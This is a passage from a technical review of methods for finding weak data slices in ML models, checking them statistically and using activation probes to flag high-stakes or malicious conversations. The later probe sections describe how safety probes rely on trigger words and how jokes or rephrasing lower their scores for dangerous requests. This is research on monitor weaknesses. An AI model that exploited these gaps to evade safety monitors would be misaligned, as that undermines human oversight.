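MCSD needs only a loss for each input, so it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that locates objects in driving scenes. Average precision (a standard score for object detection) for pedestrians was 71% overall but 54% in the slice MCSD found. For traffic lights, it was 69% overall and 57% in the slice. The sampled images from both slices were all taken at night, whereas images chosen only for their high loss showed no common pattern.

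For traffic lights, though, Spotlight found a region where the score was only 46%. Yu and colleagues prefer the more coherent slice because people can interpret it and act on it, for example by collecting more night-time images. That makes sense for repairing a model, but an evaluator who wants to know how badly the model can fail should look at both.

### Building slices from concepts

A tight cluster still has to be explained, and the text closest to it in CLIP's space may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which predict through named concepts. For example, such a model first estimates whether a bird has webbed feet or is medium-sized, then predicts the type of bird from these estimates alone.

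CB-SLICE uses only inputs that the model got wrong. For each concept, it sets the model's estimate to "absent" and then to "present" and measures how much the final prediction changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect in each class and clusters the errors by the model's estimates for those concepts. It also favors clusters whose members share the same true and estimated concepts, so that the model tends to get the same concepts wrong throughout a cluster. To explain a cluster, it changes the concept estimates again and reports the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to that cluster.

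Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with known weak slices. In Waterbirds, the slices are land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land. In CelebA, they are blond men and women with heavy make-up, and in MetaShift, cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, they are two unusual kinds of digit pair. The table gives precision-at-10 on concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other.

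| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE is clearly ahead on CelebA and MNIST-Sum, but only slightly ahead of Domino on Waterbirds and level with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its list of concepts already included the attributes that define the weak slices, such as the background behind a bird, which makes those slices much easier to find.

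The explanations may be more valuable than the scores. In one slice, the model misclassified land birds as water birds. CB-SLICE traced these errors to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly assigned to the birds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Fixing this slice calls for better recognition of size. In other slices, the model estimated the key concepts correctly but had rarely seen them together, as with blond men who do not have big noses, so it needs more examples of those combinations.

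CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, and it needs labels for concepts that cover the possible causes of failure. Developers can train such a model just to analyse their data, but that model's weaknesses may not match those of the model they intend to deploy.

### Finding weak slices of objects within images

If a model detects ten cars in a street scene but misses one bicycle, an embedding of the whole image mixes them all together. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses individual objects and replaces clustering with a test of written hypotheses.

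A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", drawing some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of objects in the dataset. A second model, which processes both images and text, then judges whether each object meets the condition. Its relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. To test this, it sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, fits a line within each of many small windows, and requires a slope above 0.2 in at least one of them. At that slope, the error rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the score.

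This test rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend, and kept rubbish containers that look like trucks. It took the steepest slope from many windows, some with as few as five objects, so it could easily have accepted chance patterns. But a stricter version that corrected for multiple tests performed about equally well (F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77).

To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of over 12,000 images with 42 expert-defined slices, which took annotators 1,500 hours. On the object detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which combines separate tags. GH-ESD covered 90% of the known weaknesses with 102 slices, while HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666. Tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" cannot express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. The test was cleaner than real use because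 Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers.

They also used one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Ordinary extra training on images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while extra training that emphasised the slice raised it to 33.6.

Scores from different studies of slice discovery are hard to compare, so only comparisons within one study are much help in judging which method is better. For Domino on Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 1.00, while Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72. The difference may be partly because Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set that kept the misleading link between birds and backgrounds, which leaves fewer examples of the weak slices to find.

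### Recovering missing medical metadata

Hospitals often want to check a model on groups they could name but did not record, such as images of poor quality. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which uses a separate predictor to estimate each missing attribute, such as age group or image quality, from the images. CAPRA then corrects these estimates using a small set of images with known metadata. If only 70% of the images that a predictor labels "poor quality" are poor, CAPRA moves the estimated probability of poor quality for such images towards 70%. It also gives less weight to uncertain estimates.

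Li and colleagues checked how well the resulting groups matched the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure. On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups matched it for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters made from the images alone. On photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 82% and 29%. On chest X-rays, CAPRA reached 71%, slightly below the image clusters' 72% and well below the 84% of ExMap, which clusters maps of the image areas that influenced a prediction. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the data had known metadata.

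Performance differed most by age for the retinal photographs and by the lesion's place on the body for the skin images. A hospital therefore can't reuse another specialty's list of problem groups. CAPRA works only with attributes that someone has chosen, so it would not reveal the problem with chest drains unless "drain" were one of them.

### Searching the representations of language models

With language models, it is often unclear what counts as an error, because a text can continue in many acceptable ways. *BehaviorBox* avoids this problem by comparing two models and looking for kinds of words that one predicts better than the other.

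For each word in a large collection of text, BehaviorBox takes a contextual embedding of 768 numbers and appends the probability that each of the two models gave the word. These two numbers would have little influence among 770, so BehaviorBox scales them up until they make up 70% of the vector's magnitude. γ serves the same purpose in Domino. BehaviorBox then breaks the vectors down into 3,000 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. Unlike clusters, features can overlap, so one word can belong to several slices. BehaviorBox keeps the features that show a clear gap between the models, and a language model describes the words that activate each one most strongly.

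On about 80 million words, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was better on average at predicting text than its chat version. But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that BehaviorBox found, many of which involved conversation and common phrases. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had nearly the same average score but differed on many kinds of formatting and punctuation, which shows that two language models with nearly the same average can have different weak spots. These models are now old, and errors on tabs and commas rarely have serious consequences.

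Another approach involves a person in the search. In 2025, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of an error that may belong to a wider pattern, perhaps a tendency to place cold cities too far north. In active slice discovery, a classifier learns from a few confirmed members of a slice and then picks further examples for a person to check. After each answer, it updates its estimate of which inputs belong to the slice.

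Zhang and colleagues simulated training a classifier to identify slices of data from a limited number of human labels, using online comments that people had already labelled. The classifier used activations from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. For the slice of comments that readers had marked with "disagree", it identified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of 12,504 labels (2%), close to its accuracy with all the labels. The best strategy was to request labels for the comments on which the classifier was least certain.

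The 2% figure comes from one slice and one carefully tuned classifier. A simpler classifier on the same activations needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% accuracy. With features from a sparse autoencoder instead, it reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments share distinctive words. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier works when a slice is small. If a fifth of the comments belong to the slice, answering "no" every time is 80% accurate. The simulation started from slices that people had already defined, so it tested how few labels are needed to outline a suspected slice and did not test whether the method can find unsuspected ones.

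### What the choice of representation decides

All of these methods need a representation that separates the weak inputs from the others. Suppose an air traffic system receives 900 messages like "climb to FL350" and errs on 2% of them, and 100 messages like "climb to FL350 after RIVER" and errs on 40%. If the embedding mixes the two kinds completely, every large region has an error rate of about 5.8%, so none can be identified as weak.

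Weighting errors more heavily does not solve this. It could put all 58 errors into one group, 40 of them from messages with "after RIVER", but leave out the 60 such messages that the system understood. The group's error rate would then be 100% whatever the cause. The same problem arises with CB-SLICE, which analyzes only errors. An evaluator who finds such a group still has to describe it, collect all the inputs that fit the description and measure the error rate on those.

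A model's own activations can be a poor representation for finding its weak regions. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's mixture model on different embeddings. For photographs, embeddings from CLIP and from BiT, an image-only model, gave equally good results on trained models. Both beat the activations of the model under test by nearly 15 percentage points of precision-at-10. The activations did much better on slices that broke a correlation. A model that relies on chest drains has to encode whether there is a drain, so its activations separate the two groups. A model that has never learned to distinguish a rare disease from a common one may produce the same activations for both, in which case the slice can't be found from them.

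An outside embedding also fails to capture some differences between inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained other embeddings for medical data. On simulated models with errors concentrated in a known slice, the search for that slice had a precision-at-10 of 0.70 with embeddings trained on brain-wave recordings and doctors' reports, and 0.53 with a seizure detector's activations. It therefore seems sensible to search at least two spaces, using the model's own activations to find shortcuts and an outside embedding to find differences that those activations don't capture. For air traffic messages, an evaluator could first check whether pairs of messages that need different safe responses are far enough apart in either space.

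None of these searches ranks slices by harm. As with SliceLine, an evaluator could weight each input's loss by the harm an error would cause before running MCSD. They would then need to adjust λ, since a few very harmful errors could otherwise outweigh coherence. Domino has no way to include such a weight, so an evaluator would have to rank its slices by harm afterwards.

A search for errors can also find only the kinds of failure that occur in the test data, which Wang and colleagues name as a major limitation of their method. Without any failures in that data, evaluators can still use activations to train a probe (a small classifier that flags high-stakes inputs) or to estimate how often a very rare failure would occur.

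## Can a discovered slice be trusted?

A slice search returns its top-ranked candidates whether or not the model's errors follow any pattern, so a high error rate on a discovered slice may be due to chance. Even if the high rate is real, it may hold only for the inputs in the slice and not for the wider group that a person thinks they represent. An evaluator needs to check for both problems before acting on the slice.

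### How chance produces weak slices

Suppose a model errs on 20% of messages at random, and an evaluator sorts 1,000 messages into 20 topics of 50 each. No topic is harder than another. Any single topic has a 6% chance of containing 15 or more errors, an error rate of at least 30%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 71%, and the worst topic's error rate will average about 31%. With 1,000 such topics, the worst would have an error rate of about 40%. If the evaluator then collected 50 new messages on the worst topic, the expected error rate on those messages would be 20%.

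This exaggeration is the selection effect. It arises when someone picks the largest of many measured differences and reports its size from the same data. It exaggerates real weaknesses too, because the top-ranked slices tend to be those where chance has added to the errors caused by real difficulty.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups are too high for a related reason. For the variance, they worked out the excess exactly:

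expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.0032, so the topics' measured error rates would typically be almost 6 percentage points away from 20%. This excess variance grows as groups shrink. Resampling the data to get an error bar doesn't remove it, because the resampled figures are too high as well. On census income data, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but a measure that subtracted the excess did not.

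Testing each slice separately for significance is not enough either. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* reports that when there are no real patterns, 20 independent tests at a 5% threshold have a more than 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 tests have a more than 99% chance.

According to the same 2025 paper, the usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

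### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection*, by Repantis, Gawde and Singh, describes JANUS, a procedure for checking error patterns before anyone reports them. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", without looking at the errors that will be used to test them. The auditor also splits the test examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.

On the discovery set, JANUS calculates each property's lift, which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the error rate among those without it. To estimate how large a lift chance can produce, it creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original property but no real connection with the errors.

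JANUS then looks for a threshold τ that few decoys reach. For each candidate threshold, it calculates

estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose lift, positive or negative, is at least τ in size. Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and that 6 properties and 8 decoys have lifts of at least 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys pass, chance alone would let through about 0.4 of the 10 properties. Dividing by the 6 that passed gives an estimate of 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less.

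The properties that pass go on to the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if its lift there has the same sign as before and is at least 10 points, with enough examples both inside and outside the slice.

In a controlled audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find renewal codes in linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Some questions needed one lookup, from project to code, and others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The error rate was 65% on the long-lookup slice and 7.5% outside it. JANUS confirmed the long-lookup property and five others, four of which were combinations that included long lookups. In several errors, the model returned the vendor or subsidiary instead of the code. The researchers had built in the long lookups as a difficulty, so the audit shows that JANUS can recover a strong known pattern but not that it can find an unsuspected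 one.

JANUS confirmed no high-error groups on two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which asks about long texts. SliceLine, the exact search over combinations of labels, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. The two methods searched different sets of candidates, so their results are not directly comparable, and some of SliceLine's groups may be real.

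A difference in error rate found on one set of examples can shrink on another. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, the error rate was 36 points lower for texts dense with names and similar phrases on the discovery examples, but only 5 points lower on the holdout examples.

### Are the decoys worth having?

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is an older way to limit false discoveries. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position r where the p-value is at most q × r / L, and selects every property up to that position. With 10 properties and q = 10%, it selects a single property only if its p-value is at most 0.01, but it selects two together if both p-values are at most 0.02.

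Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. To compare false positives, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern, and counted how often each method still selected a property.

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | With holdout check | JANUS, discovery only | With holdout check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
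| Controlled | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout check removed most of the false reports for both methods, and Benjamini–Hochberg made fewer than JANUS throughout. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 lowered JANUS's final rate from 8.4% to 3.7%, still higher than Benjamini–Hochberg's. The researchers tested only JANUS on how well it detects planted patterns, so Benjamini–Hochberg may miss more real ones. Still, these results give an auditor little reason to prefer decoys to Benjamini–Hochberg, and they support keeping the holdout check.

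### What a clean result is worth

Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real pattern. To estimate it for JANUS, the researchers simulated a property that applied to half the examples and raised the error rate from a base of 40%. JANUS confirmed the property in fewer than 10% of simulations when the increase was 5 to 15 points. For an 80% chance of confirmation, the increase had to be 36 to 37 points at the sample sizes of the controlled audit and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points at that of LongBench v2. The two benchmarks could therefore contain serious weaknesses that JANUS had almost no chance of confirming.

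For slices that make up a small share of the data, power is lower still. *Measurement Under Selection* gives an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples needed:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)]

Here δ is the true difference in error rates, c is the smallest difference the auditor will report, p₀ is the error rate outside the slice and π is the slice's share of the examples. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. With p₀ = 40%, δ = 15 points and c = 10 points, the auditor needs about 280 holdout examples if half of them belong to the slice, and about 1,470 if 5% do. The formula leaves out the discovery stage, so the total number needed is higher.

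High-consequence subsets are often so small that a model can make no errors on them by chance. If a model errs on 5% of questions about drug doses and the test set has 30 such questions, there is a 21% chance that it will answer all 30 correctly.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) notes that an audit may find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The output looks the same in each case. In tests on synthetic patient data, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. When given the wrong columns to examine, it recovered the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The paper also notes that a comparison of miss rates depends on how many patients have the disease. A group of 200 patients with 10 cases of sepsis provides only 10 chances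 to see a miss.

Real medical data can be just as sparse. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports confidence intervals for balanced accuracy that are 21 points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other groups, and a 100-point interval includes every possible value.

Splitting the data makes small slices even smaller. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead resample the audit data to calculate bounds that hold for many groups at once. The simplest version gave useless bounds for all but the largest groups, so they rescaled it to work better for smaller ones. Such methods make better use of the data, but they can't make up for missing examples.

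### When a real pattern gets the wrong name

A slice from a representation space is a set of inputs, and someone has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They used a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs and focused on five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Some slices came from Domino, the mixture-model method, and some from PlaneSpot, which clusters the tested model's activations together with its confidence. As a baseline, they also made slices from randomly chosen errors.

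Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of up to 20 photographs each and, for every slice, described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. Johnson and colleagues then searched for photographs that matched each description, ranking them with CLIP and checking the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison set.

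By this standard, 51% of the descriptions were correct overall. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

A slice's coherence did not predict whether a participant's description of it was correct. Participants judged that about 13 of the 20 photographs in the algorithms' slices matched their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of matches had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all of the algorithms' slices. The three people who saw each slice all described the same group in only a quarter of cases.

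Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms mislead because they look for errors. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of giraffes with zebras, and the model misses the giraffe in 100 of them, the same 20% as for giraffes in general. An algorithm might put 20 of these misses into one slice. The slice is coherent because every photograph shows a zebra, and a viewer would naturally conclude that zebras confuse the model. The slice leaves out the 400 zebra photographs that the model got right, which would correct that impression. Here too, selection exaggerates a weakness, this time through the choice of examples within a group.

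The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the matching photographs. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main test therefore compared only photographs that CLIP had ranked highly. The table shows the results when Johnson and colleagues instead compared the matches with all photographs of the object, and when they also changed the ranking to favour photographs that fit the full description better than they fit the object's name alone.

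| Source of slices | Main test | Compared with all photographs | Changed ranking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino led every time, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any single percentage. The participants were students looking at everyday scenes, and doctors or engineers might describe slices from their own fields better.

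### What later methods have changed

Several later tools start from a written description or let people test one. SemSlicer addresses the zebra problem by labeling every input that fits a description, including those the model got right. GH-ESD generates hypotheses first and then tests them against the errors. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite the user study as a reason for building VISLIX, an interactive system in which experts can describe a slice and see how a model performs on it. When VISLIX finds slices itself, it clusters only the errors but adds nearby correct detections before calculating performance.

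Evaluations of slice discovery have changed less. Konforti and colleagues grade CB-SLICE partly by whether the errors in each discovered slice come from the same known weak slice. They prefer this to checking whether a method groups all the errors from a known slice, because one broad slice can contain several distinct problems. This measure is reasonable for diagnosing a fault, but a high grade does not show that the model does badly on all inputs that fit the slice's description.

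Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied discovery and confirmation to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They fitted a simplified version of Domino on about 22,000 images, then measured the model's accuracy in the resulting 15 groups on another 22,000. They left the true labels out of the clustering, so it could not select for errors directly. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups. In 11 of them, it differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, even after a correction for the number of tests, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

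The descriptions of slices are less reliable. In one group, which Bissoto and colleagues associate with men with a high body-mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. They suggest that doctors could manually assess patients with these characteristics. But their breakdown by patient records shows a detection rate of 48% for all men and 47% for all patients with a body-mass index above 40. They give no figure for men with a high body-mass index, so the model could still do worse on them. More likely, the description fits many patients on whom the model does no worse than usual, and something else sets the group apart.

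Some groups had no clear description. Two had similar profiles in the patient records, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A hospital could still use such groups, because the clustering software can assign a new X-ray to a group without knowing the diagnosis. The hospital could send every X-ray in a group where the model performs poorly to a specialist while researchers look for the cause.

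### Discover, then confirm

Taken together, these results support a procedure with four steps:

1. Search for weak slices on one sample, and keep another sample out of the search entirely. Treat the results as candidates.
2. Define each candidate in words, precisely enough that another person could decide whether a new input belongs. Do this before looking at the errors in the second sample. If people describe a slice differently, test each description and count it as a separate candidate.
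3. Collect every input in the second sample that fits the description, or a random selection of them, including those the model got right. If there are too few, gather new ones without choosing them for their resemblance to the original failures.
4. Measure the error rate on these inputs, and report it with a confidence interval.

The second step may take several attempts. When Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer with a researcher, the slice for "gender" filled up with texts that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances and changed the description. Such changes are harmless before the final measurement, but rewording the description until the slice's error rate looks high would bring back the selection effect.

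The fourth step needs the right kind of interval. The usual one, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), has zero width if the model makes no errors, however few inputs there are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 questions, such 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for very small patient groups. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

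[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured error rate, n is the number of inputs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the example with 20 topics, suppose the worst topic shows 15 errors in 50 new messages. The Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44%, which still includes the overall rate of 20%. With 60 errors in 200 new messages, it runs from 24% to 37%, and the weakness is probably real. An evaluator who tests several slices should use wider intervals. Questions about the same passage, or images from the same patient, also need an interval that allows for their similarity, since they provide less information than the same number of unrelated inputs.

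For a high-consequence subset, the upper end of the interval matters most. If the model makes no errors on 30 dose questions, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 11%, so it could still be wrong on as many as one dose question in nine. An evaluator who chose the subset in advance because of its stakes can skip the search and use all the available examples to narrow that interval.

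## How are high-stakes inputs identified before the model has failed on them?

Unlike searches for weak slices, which need errors to work with, judging an input's stakes only requires considering what harm an error would do. The simplest approach is for people to sort inputs into classes before testing begins.

### Classes that people set in advance

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes five classes for the fields in a financial document:

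| Class | Kind of field |
|---|---|
| C0 | Cosmetic, with no effect on meaning |
| C1 | Descriptive, with low impact |
| C2 | Relevant to operations |
| C3 | Financially material, or critical to someone's identity |
| C4 | Critical to safety, compliance or the law |

A field's class depends on how the organisation uses it. The same date might be C2 if people only use it to search for documents, but C4 if a filing deadline depends on it, so an evaluator can't copy a list of critical fields from one workflow to another. The organisation assigns the classes before the evaluation, which stops anyone from downgrading a field after seeing that the model misreads it. The framework reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how consistently different people would assign the classes.

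*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four tiers, R0 to R3, by how reversible they are and how much they could affect. The tier depends on the details of the action as well as the tool. For example, a bulk deletion without a filter can belong in a higher tier than one with a filter. A list of dangerous tools would miss this difference. Other schemes rate objects on the road, or parts of an air traffic instruction, by the danger of missing them.

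Rules like these suit inputs with a fixed form. But people can write anything to a chatbot, so sorting their messages by stakes requires reading each one.

### Activation probes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) automated the identification of high-stakes inputs in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call a conversation high-stakes if the language model's outputs or actions in it could have substantial real-world consequences. The label describes the situation, not the quality of the reply, so a conversation about an overdose is high-stakes even if the model answers carefully and correctly. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) separates stakes from reply quality by training another probe for harmful replies.

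A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as its input. McKenzie and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers. Their probes use layer 31. The simplest one calculates

p = σ( (1/S) × Σₛ θ · aₛ )

where aₛ is the list of activations for token s, S is the number of tokens and θ is a list of learned weights. The product θ · aₛ gives each token a score, and σ converts the average score into a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only θ and leaves the language model as it was.

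Averaging is one way to pool the tokens' scores. Suppose a message has ten tokens, of which the first scores 6 and the others −1. With the same token scores, four ways of pooling give very different results:

| Pooling | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Only the final token | 0.27 |
| Mean | All tokens equally | 0.43 |
| Softmax | All tokens, with more weight on higher scores | 0.76 |
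| Maximum | Only the highest-scoring token | 0.998 |

A fifth method averages the scores within each run of 40 tokens and takes the highest average. The attention probe learns a second list of weights, which determines how much each token counts, regardless of its score. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Using only the last token consistently worked badly.

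### Synthetic training, real tests

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. It first invented pairs of situations with the same subject and kinds of people but different stakes, then wrote a message for each situation, varying the language, tone, length and style. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's students are losing interest in a composting project. The pairing makes it harder for a probe to treat a topic or an anxious tone as a sign of high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous messages and some that contained telltale words. Even so, a classifier based on word counts alone correctly classified 88.9% of the training data.

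The test sets came from six existing collections: chatbot conversations involving harmful requests, agents using tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Five of the six consist of natural text. GPT-4o judged half of the examples in each set to be high-stakes.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The attention probe averaged 0.916, down from over 0.99 on synthetic test messages. It beat Gemma-3-12B, whether that model was only prompted to judge the stakes or also given extra training on the synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the probe when prompted, but better after the extra training. The best monitor was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, for which McKenzie and colleagues report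 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

AUROC makes all of these monitors look better than they are. At a threshold that flags only 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes examples and the best language model caught 55%.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B and 140 billion for Llama-3.3-70B, a reduction of six to seven orders of magnitude. But this assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation, so the probe can reuse its activations. An evaluator with text that the model has not processed would first have to run the model on it, at least as far as layer 31, which would eliminate most of the reduction in compute.

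Adapting a probe also takes little labelled data. As few as 32 examples from the setting where it would operate improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Because the probe takes little compute, it can score every conversation, and a language model can re-examine only the uncertain ones. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model a chosen share of conversations, those with probe scores nearest the median, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of the conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as running that model on all of them.

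Looking for uncertain cases around the median makes sense only because half of each test set is high-stakes. If 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, nearly every conversation around the median will be ordinary, and running the costly model on those conversations will be a waste. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one and passes the rest to a language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

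The Google team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss when choosing thresholds. That weighting suits a system that blocks users' requests. An evaluator collecting test cases can discard false alarms, so a much lower threshold makes more sense.

### Does the probe recognise stakes or just words?

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious requests had learned mostly phrasing and trigger words. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but one, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-70B, caught only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in another dataset. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts as malicious.

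The high-stakes probe seems more robust. It far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics on the six test collections, so it must use more than vocabulary. But it still has some of the same faults. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes could lower its score for dangerous requests. In a request about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe classified the request as low-stakes because the attention weights were greater on "research" and "purposes".

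Probes can improve without new training examples. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC on unseen datasets of malicious prompts by up to about 4 points. Most of the gain remained when the instruction named the classes only "A" and "B", so the higher AUROC doesn't show that the probe learned what makes a request harmful.

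### Using a probe to collect test cases

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and a probe that catches 43% of those and flags 1% of the rest. It flags 430 high-stakes conversations and 990 ordinary ones, which a person can then sort. A random sample of the same size, 1,420, would contain only about 14 high-stakes conversations, so the probe lets the evaluator find about 30 times as many for the same amount of reading.

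But it has also missed 570 high-stakes conversations. If the language model errs on 4% of those that the probe found and 12% of those it missed, the evaluator will report an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 8.6%. In general,

estimated rate − true rate = (1 − r) × (error rate on found inputs − error rate on missed inputs)

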